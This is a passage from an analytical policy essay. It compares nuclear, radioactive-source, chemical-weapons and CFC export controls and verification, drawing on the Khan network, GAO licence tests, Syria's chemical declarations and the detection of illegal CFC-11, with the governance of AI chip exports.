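Routine export checks therefore contributed little to the seizure. American and British intelligence agencies had known since 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, according to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. They let the network continue until it seemed dangerous. Waiting allowed them to learn about more of its suppliers and customers, but also gave the network three more years to deliver goods.

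Few participants received much punishment. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, received a presidential pardon the next day, and spent five years under house arrest. Pakistani authorities questioned about twenty associates and prosecuted none. Prosecutors in eight other countries charged about fifteen people in the first years of the investigation, and sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Governments may have limited their cooperation to protect intelligence sources. Pakistan's export rules were also contradictory, according to NTI's *A.Q. Khan Revelations*, and Khan was a national hero who had run a state laboratory.

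### Making every country responsible

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no authority over countries that hadn't joined. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. Governments must make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of related goods and penalise violators, though each government writes and enforces its own laws.

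The Proliferation Security Initiative aims to stop shipments in transit. President George W. Bush launched it in May 2003, and more than 100 governments have since endorsed it. They promise to use their existing powers to stop and search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying weapons materials. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters, and it gives nobody a new right to board a foreign ship without permission. American officials have credited it with the *BBC China* seizure, but the intelligence operation behind it began years before the initiative. Participants publish few details of what they intercept, so outsiders can't tell how often the initiative succeeds.

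Catch-all controls require an exporter to apply for a licence to sell even an unlisted item if it knows, or the government tells it, that the item is for a weapons programme. Several countries introduced such rules in the early 1990s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004. With a rule like this, Britain could have stopped the inverters without first changing its control list. BIS used a similar power when it wrote to Nvidia about the H20.

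A catch-all rule works only if somebody knows what the buyer intends. In a presentation on Resolution 1540, Stewart calls such controls useful but reactive, and says they depend on sharing information because the people who could know about an illicit purchase often can't act on it. The UK Parliament's *Quadripartite Select Committee Written Evidence* describes UK controls as generally adequate for trade with states, except where front companies and re-exports are involved. Front companies and re-exports are also the main gaps in the chip cases.

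### How well states carry out the rules

*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public comparison of national export controls. It was published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that favours strong controls. The index scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators. Only 76 had export laws that covered both nuclear and dual-use goods comprehensively. The average score was 579 out of 1,300, and no country received more than 83 per cent of the points.

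| Area | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 63% |
| International commitments | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 54% |
| Enforcement | 42% |
| Ability to stop the financing of illicit trade | 30% |

Governments thus do better at passing laws than at enforcing them or tracing payments. Countries that could supply weapons technology scored considerably higher on average than those that smugglers might use for transshipment. This difference matters more than the global average, because a smuggling network needs only one country with weak controls on its route.

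The average score rose by 33 points in two years, and the number of countries with at least 1,000 points rose from six to 20. But the scores partly reflect the institute's choice of indicators and weights, and a good score doesn't guarantee results. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Strategic Challenge* described the response to Russia's illicit purchases as "subpar", even among the countries most committed to stopping such trade and most able to do so. According to the 2024 index, no international body has a mandate to evaluate national controls independently.

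### Whether supply controls work

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks controls can no longer stop a determined state. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s type without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

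Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier to nuclear weapons had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. States still have to know how to run a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq struggled to do. Kemp therefore wants governments to focus on why states want nuclear weapons, including the threats they face and the status they hope to gain.

David Albright, the founder of the Institute for Science and International Security, argues that controls have delayed weapons programmes and exposed them. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) says that roughly two dozen countries had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and that almost all relied on foreign supplies to an important extent. The 2024 index says that without foreign goods the Iranian and North Korean programmes would "grind to a halt".

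The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kemp asks what states could build for themselves, while Albright's evidence concerns what they bought. A government may import a part because that is quicker or cheaper, so a purchase doesn't prove that it couldn't have made the part. But Kemp's cases include Italy and Sweden, industrial countries that never built a bomb. Their experience is weaker evidence about whether a poorer country under sanctions could build and run a secret plant.

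Some evidence suggests that controls delayed Iran's nuclear programme. In 2013 Albright and Stricker, in *Flawed Bloomberg Article on Iran Nuclear Sanctions*, described shortages that had forced Iran to make poor substitutes for imported goods. They conceded that the strategy "has not worked perfectly", since Iran was still installing centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* also cites evidence that sanctions and other pressure slowed the programme without stopping it. By June 2025 Iran had built up a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Nobody can say how long the controls delayed the programme, because Iran also faced sabotage and broader sanctions at the same time.

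Montgomery argues that Khan's help slowed down the states that received it. The stolen designs were incomplete and difficult to use, and they came without the practical knowledge of the people who had made them. By Kemp's estimate, Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two years for simpler designs that countries developed themselves. If foreign help caused the difference, blocking purchases could push a state towards a faster route. But the comparison doesn't show that help was the cause because, as Montgomery acknowledges, states that seek help are often those least able to use it, and they might have been slow on their own too.

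The evidence for exposure is better. Khan's customers used many of the same parts, so intelligence agencies that recognised one order could connect it to the others. A shipment to Libya was seized, and Libya then lost its programme. Weiss points out in a review of Albright's book on the network that unnamed sources may have wanted to promote a particular version of events, so Albright's account of the Libyan case needs some caution. The evidence for the seizure itself doesn't depend on those sources.

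A secret programme can also take a long time to expose. Iran's centrifuge programme stayed secret for more than 15 years, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, even though Iran was buying from Khan for much of that time. A state that needs no imports places no suspicious orders that could be detected.

The evidence therefore supports Kemp's view that prevention has limits and Albright's view that controls are valuable against states that still depend on imports. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, similarly argues that Kemp's case for paying more attention to motives deserves debate, but that controls still make a weapons programme harder.

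### Parallels with chip smuggling

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Some of them compare controls on chips with controls on weapon-usable material. For smuggling, nuclear equipment is the closer comparison, because centrifuge parts and AI servers both travel as commercial goods with ordinary-looking paperwork.

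Some of the same trading hubs appear in both nuclear and chip smuggling. Malaysia made and shipped parts for Khan's network, and it is now a transit country or false destination in several chip cases. In 2013 Albright, Stricker and Wood listed Hong Kong, India and Southeast Asia among the likely future sources of illicit nuclear goods. A decade later all three appeared in the chip shipments that C4ADS traced. The 2013 list also contained China, Russia, Brazil and much of eastern Europe, which makes the forecast less impressive.

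Weak controls explain part of this overlap. Malaysia, for example, had no general law on strategic exports until 2010. Smugglers also like busy ports, where one more container of machinery attracts little attention. Dubai offered Khan both weak controls and a busy port. Singapore has stricter trade laws than Dubai had then, but they leave a gap for chips that only American law restricts.

Smugglers in both trades also disguised goods with false shipping descriptions and used front companies to order for hidden customers. According to *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, procurement networks change their methods when governments respond, so officials end up reacting to the previous technique.

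In both cases, governments left known gaps in enforcement for reasonable political purposes. Britain was cautious about involving the Soviet Union in its campaign over Pakistan's inverters because it feared pushing Pakistan closer to the Soviets. According to the Wisconsin Project, the United States did little to make the emirates stop illicit arms trade because it depended on them for regional stability and military bases. The United States made a similar choice when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths.

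## Lessons from radioactive sources, chemicals and banned refrigerants

Hospitals, factories and garages use radioactive sources, toxic chemicals and refrigerants every day, whereas few organisations have a legitimate need for plutonium or centrifuges. Regulators therefore can't treat every buyer as a suspect, and the same is true of AI chips. American sellers of radioactive sources have accepted forged licences, Syria hid part of its chemical weapons programme from inspectors, and smugglers carried refrigerants from countries that still allowed their production into countries that had banned it.

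### Testing the licences for radioactive sources

A sealed radioactive source is a small piece of radioactive material in a metal capsule. Doctors use them to treat cancer, and engineers use them to check welds for flaws. In the United States a buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 states that have taken over licensing from it. Since 2001 the main security worry has been a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It would probably kill few people, but it could make part of a city unusable for a long time.

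The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by the harm they could do to someone close to them. Category 3 begins at the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times. Sources in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to injure anyone permanently.

GAO, the US Congress's auditor, has tested the licensing system three times with undercover investigators:

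| Test | Licence applications | Attempts to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two: one granted, one withdrawn | Two suppliers agreed to sell |
| 2016 | Three: one granted, two refused | Suppliers agreed to sell |
| 2022 | None | Three orders: two succeeded, one failed |

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to the Senate, describes how investigators applied for licences to buy radioactive material for two companies that existed only on paper. The NRC sent one company a genuine licence after about four weeks, without visiting it. The investigators applied to a state regulator for the other, but withdrew the application when the examiner wanted to see the company's office, because it had none. Two suppliers then agreed to sell the licensed company more radioactive material than its licence permitted, based on a falsified copy. One of them said it did not check customers'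 licences with the NRC.

The NRC suspended the licensing programme while it worked out what to change. It also played down the danger, saying that the bomb GAO described would give people about as much radiation as a CAT scan (NRC, 2007). Officials had presumed that applicants were honest until 2008, when the NRC dropped that presumption and told its offices to visit every applicant they did not already know. The states had to do the same.

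For the next test, GAO rented premises for three fictitious companies and left them empty, so a careful visitor should have refused all three. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials refused two, largely because of what they saw on the visit, but the official in the third case accepted the company's assurances. Suppliers then agreed to sell that company a category 2 quantity. The refusals suggest that the visits helped, but three attempts are too few to measure how often visits fail. One failure in three is statistically compatible with a failure rate anywhere between 1 and 91 per cent.

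In the latest test, the investigators showed sellers forged licences instead of applying for real ones. Two sellers shipped category 3 sources, which the investigators refused on delivery, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because the licence "was identified as fraudulent". Better visits could not have prevented the two sales, since a visit protects only against people who apply. The NRC had improved the way it issued licences, and the investigators then tested the sellers who relied on those licences. The three tests therefore don't show a system getting steadily better or worse.

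### Tracking the larger sources

GAO found in 2003 that nobody knew how many sealed sources there were in the United States, because regulators counted licence holders rather than sources. In 2009 the NRC started a national tracking system for category 1 and 2 sources. A licence holder who makes, ships, receives, dismantles or disposes of one of these sources must report it by the end of the next business day, with the serial number and the address. The system records changes of holder but does not track shipments in transit.

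Since 2013 the NRC has also run a verification system that combines the tracking records with its files of licences. Before handing over a category 1 or 2 source, the seller must use this system or contact the regulator that issued the licence. The electronic check shows whether the licence is genuine, whether it covers the material, and whether the buyer already holds the maximum it allows. A buyer cannot pass this check with a forged or altered licence, because the seller relies on the issuer's record instead of the buyer's copy.

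The burden of verification seems manageable. The NRC counts about 11,000 transfers of these larger sources a year, or about 40 each working day, and about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities are in use. Because of the verification requirement, GAO did not try to buy any in 2022. The NRC takes GAO's decision as agreement that the controls work. They are better designed, but undercover buyers have not tested them as they did the controls on smaller sources.

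### The dispute over smaller sources

Sellers of category 3 sources still have no specific duty to check a buyer's licence with the agency that issued it, and the national system doesn't track these sources. NRC staff proposed tracking them in 2009. They argued that the sources are dangerous in themselves, that several together can amount to a category 2 quantity, and that better accounting would justify the extra work. The commissioners split two to two, so the proposal failed.

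After the 2016 and 2022 tests, the NRC staff proposed a narrower rule that did not include tracking. *Proposed Rule* (Dorman, 2022) asked the commissioners to make sellers of category 3 sources confirm licences with the issuer or through the verification system. The proposal waited 15 months. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that two commissioners approved it and two approved part and rejected part. This counted as another tie, so the rule failed. GAO noted in March 2026 that the NRC's position had not changed.

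The disagreement is mostly about which kinds of harm to count. The NRC considers early deaths and direct injuries from radiation, as it told The Washington Times (2024), and a category 3 source would rarely cause either. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost property. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, in which a source too small for category 3 cost $156 million in cleaning and other expenses. GAO's earlier work also estimated hundreds of deaths from the evacuation after a category 3 dirty bomb. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), two other federal offices working on radiological security consider economic damage and run programmes to protect material that the NRC's rules leave vulnerable.

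GAO's case for verifying licences is stronger than its case for tracking sources, because verification takes less effort. A seller can verify a licence with a phone call, which is worth doing even if the risk is as low as the NRC believes. Tracking requires a continuous record of many more sources. But with verification alone, the regulator can confirm what a buyer may hold without knowing how much it has already bought from other sellers.

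Progress on the licences themselves has also been slow. The NRC decided in 2008 that replacing some 20,000 paper licences would be impractical and too expensive. It now plans to add codes that sellers can check electronically, and expects to finish in early 2027, according to GAO. A bill that would require both tracking and verification for category 3 had not left its House committee by February 2026. In June, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported to the NRC's chairman that the agency had carried out none of GAO's priority recommendations in the previous year.

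The NRC is proposing to relax security for the larger sources, under a presidential order to reduce the burden of its regulations. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) would end the reinvestigation, every ten years, of people with unescorted access. The NRC says no reinvestigation has ever led a licence holder to withdraw somebody's access. The proposal would also end the weekly check that category 2 sources are still in place, which the NRC justifies by saying that workers handle many of these sources daily and would notice a loss. That is convincing for a device in daily use but less so for one in a storeroom. The agency planned to publish the final rule on 23 November 2026, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

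### How the chemical weapons treaty sorts chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons entirely and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists the convention among the models for a system that could halt large AI training runs.

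The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This prevents a government from escaping the ban by inventing a new poison. But inspectors can't see a purpose, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. A member must declare plants that handle more than a certain amount a year:

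| Group | Ordinary uses | Declaration threshold | Routine inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Almost none outside research and protection | 100 g for most permitted laboratories | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Some, in modest amounts | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, by chemical | Ten times as much |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Large-scale industry, including plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
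| Most other organic chemicals | Very many | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The thresholds for the other groups are much higher, because inspectors could never visit every business that uses a common industrial chemical.

On a routine inspection, the team compares the declaration with the plant and its records, and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The host gets 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for a Schedule 3 plant. The OPCW normally carries out about 240 industrial inspections a year across around 5,000 eligible sites, so it visits each site about once in 20 years on average, and the more sensitive ones more often. Members also report their trade in listed chemicals. The exporter's and the importer's figures often disagree, for much the same reasons as the Malaysian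 and Chinese figures for servers.

The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions about undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a vote of three-quarters of its members. The accused country may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment, and it can delay entry to the site for several days.

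No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may be reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind an accusation, or fear that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. An inspection that finds nothing can also make a guilty country look innocent. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after 29 years without a request, a government planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

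### Export controls on chemicals

Members of the Australia Group control trade in chemicals that could be used to make weapons. After UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, supplier countries realised that Iraq had bought much of what it needed from their own companies. In 1985, at Australia's suggestion, fifteen countries and the European Commission met to align their export rules. The group now has 42 member countries and the EU. It has no treaty, and each government decides on its own licences.

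Members of the Australia Group agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment to control. Like members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, they tell one another when they refuse an export. Before approving essentially the same sale, another member should consult the one that refused it. China, the world's largest chemical producer, is not a member, but it controls many of the same chemicals under its own laws.

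Licensing also depends on someone noticing that a shipment needs a licence. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of sending chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without the required licences between 2014 and 2016. The goods included a common solvent that can also be used to make a nerve agent. The companies said they had not known they needed licences. Belgian customs had let the shipments through, even though the war had made Syria an obvious destination to check.

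### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 41 facilities at 23 sites. By June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country. Foreign plants and a specially equipped American ship destroyed nearly all of them. This was a considerable achievement, but it did not show whether Syria had declared all the chemicals it had.

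The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to check Syria's declaration. Its members interviewed officials, compared documents and took samples at declared sites. Some samples contained traces of nerve agents that did not fit the official account. As questions accumulated, Syria changed its account and amended the declaration at least 17 times. When President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

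In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, three years after Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched those expected from the ingredients and process used for the stockpile Syria had surrendered. Investigators had samples of that stockpile only because Syria had declared it, so the declaration, though incomplete, helped provide evidence against the Syrian government.

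Syria also used chlorine as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because cities need it to purify water. Using it as a weapon is still illegal under the general definition, but members don't have to declare their stocks of it, and inspectors would not find its presence unusual. Lists work much less well for something that almost everyone has a good reason to own.

Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. This had little effect on Assad's government, which Russia protected in the UN Security Council. Russia had already used its veto to end the joint investigation in November 2017, the month after investigators blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

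After Assad's government fell, the new authorities invited the OPCW in. In 2025 the organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected to the old programme, several times the number Assad had declared. Many of these sites are only suspected, and looting and bombing have destroyed some of the evidence. Similarly, Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and after it fell in 2011 the new authorities reported stocks that Gaddafi had kept back. In both countries, inspectors could examine the undeclared part of the programme only once the people who had hidden it lost power.

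### Two deadlines for the same refrigerant

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They rise slowly into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Governments agreed to end their production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments.

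The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to phase out CFCs because they had done little to deplete the ozone layer and could less easily afford substitutes. Industrial countries had to end nearly all production and import of new CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999 and phase them out gradually by 2010. This compromise helped to bring almost every country into the treaty. It also meant that for 14 years, factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs that garages in industrial countries could not legally import.

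Demand in the rich countries did not end with production. Tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners designed for CFC-12, and converting one could cost hundreds of dollars. A driver with a leaking system wanted another refill. The US government had also put a tax on CFCs to speed up the change, and by 1995 it had reached $5.35 a pound. On a standard 30-pound cylinder this came to

30 × $5.35 ≈ $160.

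A smuggler who brought in a thousand cylinders of CFCs avoided about $160,000 in tax, and could earn more because scarcity had raised the price. The penalties and the risk of arrest were lower than for drugs. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s ranged from about 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year, and officials in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among the port's contraband.

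Much of the trade relied on exceptions in the rules. Countries could still import recycled CFCs, which customs officers can't easily tell from new ones because the molecules are the same. Traders also declared that shipments were only passing through a country, then sold them there. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and added to the supply until 2000, when donors paid to close its factories.

In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that every country should license imports and exports of new, used and recycled CFCs, with most systems due by 2000. Before then, many governments had no list of authorised traders to check shipments against. Now an exporting country could ask the importing country whether the buyer had a licence, and many governments later joined an informal scheme to do this before goods left port. This check resembles the NRC's check on large radioactive sources, except that the buyer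 and seller are in different countries.

Smuggling declined in the following decade, but licensing was only one cause. Demand fell as old cars and refrigerators were scrapped. A fund financed by industrial countries compensated manufacturers in developing countries for closing down, including up to $150 million for China's CFC producers. After 2010, smugglers had almost no legal production left to buy from. Smuggling has since returned with newer gases. When the EU sharply cut its quotas for hydrofluorocarbons in 2018, prices rose and traders smuggled in cheaper gas from neighbouring countries.

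### What the air showed about CFC-11

Licensing imports and exports doesn't reveal goods that are made and used in the same country. By 2010 governments reported making almost no CFC-11, which had been the standard gas for blowing insulating foam. The treaty relied on these reports, but scientists were also measuring the gas at remote stations around the world, independently of what governments reported.

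The method is a form of material accountancy for the whole atmosphere:

yearly change = emissions − natural destruction

CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average. In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held roughly 5.3 million tonnes of it, so sunlight destroyed about 102,000 tonnes a year (5.3 million ÷ 52). Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas. If they released 54,000 tonnes a year, the total would fall by 48,000 tonnes a year. If emissions rose to 67,000 tonnes, the total would still fall, but by only 35,000 tonnes a year.

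In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then only about half as fast. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. Changes in high-altitude winds could have caused part of the slowdown, so the real increase might have been as little as half that. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. Old foam could not easily explain a sudden rise, so the team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

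Remote stations could not pinpoint where the emissions came from. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used two stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Pollution arrives there in bursts when the wind blows from a particular region, and a computer model of the weather can trace the bursts to their origin. In 2019 the team reported that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The network could not locate the rest because it had few stations near South Asia, Africa or South America.

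The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories across the country, closed illegal producers and promised more monitoring stations.

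Two papers from 2021, led by Montzka and by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea, recorded the result:

| CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | about 52,000 | 7,200 |
| At the higher level | about 70,000 (2018) | about 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China's fell by about 10,000 tonnes from their earlier level, a little over half as much, which is close to its estimated share of the rise. The timing makes enforcement the most plausible explanation. Nobody has firmly identified where the rest of the increase came from, though part of it may be measurement error. Much of the illegally made gas is still inside new foam and will leak out for decades.

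Air measurement worked unusually well for CFC-11 because the gas has no natural source and lasts long enough to spread around the world, and because scientists had already built a monitoring network for other reasons. Even so, scientists reported the rise in emissions only several years after it began. The measurements narrowed the source to a region, but investigators still had to find the factories.

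### How the three repairs compare

A licence is good evidence only if the seller confirms it with the office that issued it. The check on large radioactive sources and the later checks on CFC traders both work this way, and both take little effort. But they cannot correct an error by the issuer. In the 2016 test, an official had granted the third company a real licence, which the issuer would have confirmed. Regulators therefore need to examine applicants carefully as well as give sellers a way to confirm licences.

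A declaration needs a check that the declarer does not control. Syria could keep inspectors out of buildings and coach the officials they interviewed, but it could not change the composition of sarin collected after an attack. China could not control what instruments on Jeju recorded. Inspecting declared sites more often would have been of limited use in either case, as with Iraq's secret nuclear sites.

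Differences between countries' rules create a trade from the looser country to the stricter one, and the profit grows as the stricter country tightens its limits. Licensing in both countries makes the trade harder, but the difference in price remains until the rules converge or demand disappears. Governments had a good reason for giving developing countries more time to give up CFCs, but smuggling was one result. They could have reduced it by starting the licensing system in 1996, when the gap between the rules opened, instead of four years later.

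Finding a violation or loophole has not always led to a fix. Emissions from eastern China fell within about a year of the first public evidence because the Chinese government had power over the factories and used it. The OPCW's team doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start but had to wait a decade for a government willing to cooperate. The NRC has known since 2007 that sellers may accept a false licence for smaller radioactive sources, but its commissioners have twice split evenly on stricter rules for them.

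## Where the comparison with chips holds and where it fails

Plutonium samples exposed North Korea's false declaration, and air measurements exposed the illegal CFC-11. AI chips leave no such traces, but they carry serial numbers and lose most of their value within a few years, which makes them easier to control than plutonium in some respects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes the comparison furthest and proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium".

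| Question | AI chips | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Hazardous goods | Effect on chip control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, one by one | Only by measurement, with errors | Sources one by one, chemicals by weight | Helps |
| Does it give off a signal? | Nothing distinctive | Radiation | Radiation from sources, CFCs in the air | Hurts |
| How much changes hands? | Millions of chips a year | Little, among few sites | From thousands of sources to millions of tonnes of chemicals | Hurts |
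| How fast does it lose value? | Within a few years | Hardly at all | Sources within months to decades, CFCs hardly at all | Helps or hurts, depending on the aim |
| Can someone use it at a distance? | Yes | No | No | Mostly hurts |
| Can something replace it? | Partly | Not in a bomb | Often | Hurts |
| Can users copy what it produces? | Yes, a model is a file | No | No | Hurts |
| Who profits from selling it? | A few very large companies | Few sellers, with a small civilian market | Many makers and dealers | Helps and hurts |
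| Who has agreed to the rule? | The United States and some allies | Nearly every country | Nearly every country, for chemical weapons and CFCs | Hurts |

### Counting chips and finding them

A large plutonium plant can have 80 kg unaccounted for through measurement error alone. Chips can be counted without such error, so if a company bought 100,000 and can show only 99,000, a thousand are missing. Checking 230 chips at random gives a 90 per cent chance of noticing a shortfall of that size, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use.

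The inspectors would need a reliable record of what the company had bought. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a register of chips that could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would also have to check the chips themselves, since the alleged Super Micro conspirators moved serial-number stickers onto replicas.

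Nvidia is expected to produce the equivalent of about nine million B200s in 2026, some 800 times the number of large radioactive sources that change hands in the United States each year. A database can hold that many entries, but following up the discrepancies would take far more staff. Most other electronics could stay outside the system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. The share has probably risen since but is still tiny.

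Undeclared chips are much harder to find. Radiation detectors at a port can pick up some nuclear material, but a crate of AI servers gives off nothing to detect. A working data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can see. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

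*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. A cluster of that size built from H100s needs roughly 7 megawatts, including cooling. The paper notes that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so in five years the same computing power would need about a tenth as much electricity, no more than a large office building uses. Developers can already link distant sites to train models, to some extent. Ansari describes start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, although these are much smaller than the leading models.

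### Ageing, renting and copying

A state that obtains enough plutonium for a bomb can keep it for centuries. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile this way because a company needs each new generation to stay competitive. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, chips sold before a given date will supply only 16 per cent of the total two years later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws a parallel with CFCs. Governments tolerated old refrigerators for years while ending CFC production, and they could similarly impose conditions on new chips and wait for the old ones to matter less.

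That works if the aim is to keep a rival behind the best models. If governments want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, progress in hardware works against them, because newer chips do the same work for less money. Gomes cites a Stanford report that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. By Epoch AI's estimate, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to 35 per cent after a year. Together they give

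0.70 × 0.35 ≈ 0.25,

so the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls by about three-quarters each year. A model that costs $100 million now would cost less than $2 million in three years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this. Sastry and colleagues accept the point, and suggest that controls on compute may affect when people gain an ability more than whether they do. Governments would then have to use the delay to prepare defences.

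Renting chips gets around rules about who may possess them, but it also helps regulators because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. Canada, by contrast, could not take back the reactor that made the plutonium for India's test.

Sastry and colleagues point out that published information about nuclear weapons has seldom been enough to build one. The published weights of an AI model, however, let someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and controls on chips cannot recall them.

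Substitute refrigerants helped end the use of CFCs because governments objected to one kind of molecule. With chips, governments want to limit the computing itself, so a Huawei processor or a more efficient algorithm partly defeats the purpose. Tight controls also encourage the search for substitutes. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry, while very lax ones let evasion continue. The model supports controls between these extremes, but finding the right level requires knowing how fast Chinese chipmakers would have progressed without controls.

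### Few sellers with a lot to gain

Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to figures Belfield cites, but several steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company. A. Q. Khan's network could order parts from an ordinary engineering firm in Malaysia, but a chip smuggler cannot find an ordinary firm to make the chips that TSMC makes.

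These companies give governments a convenient place to apply rules, but they have more to lose from those rules than nuclear suppliers do. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian buyers, so a supplier gives up little by refusing a doubtful order, while Nvidia could lose billions of dollars by refusing such orders.

The US government now has a financial interest in chip exports too. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, an arrangement that Gomes calls legally contested. It also collects a tariff on some chips bound for China. Licensing officers may well ignore this money, but the government earns more when they approve a sale.

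### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

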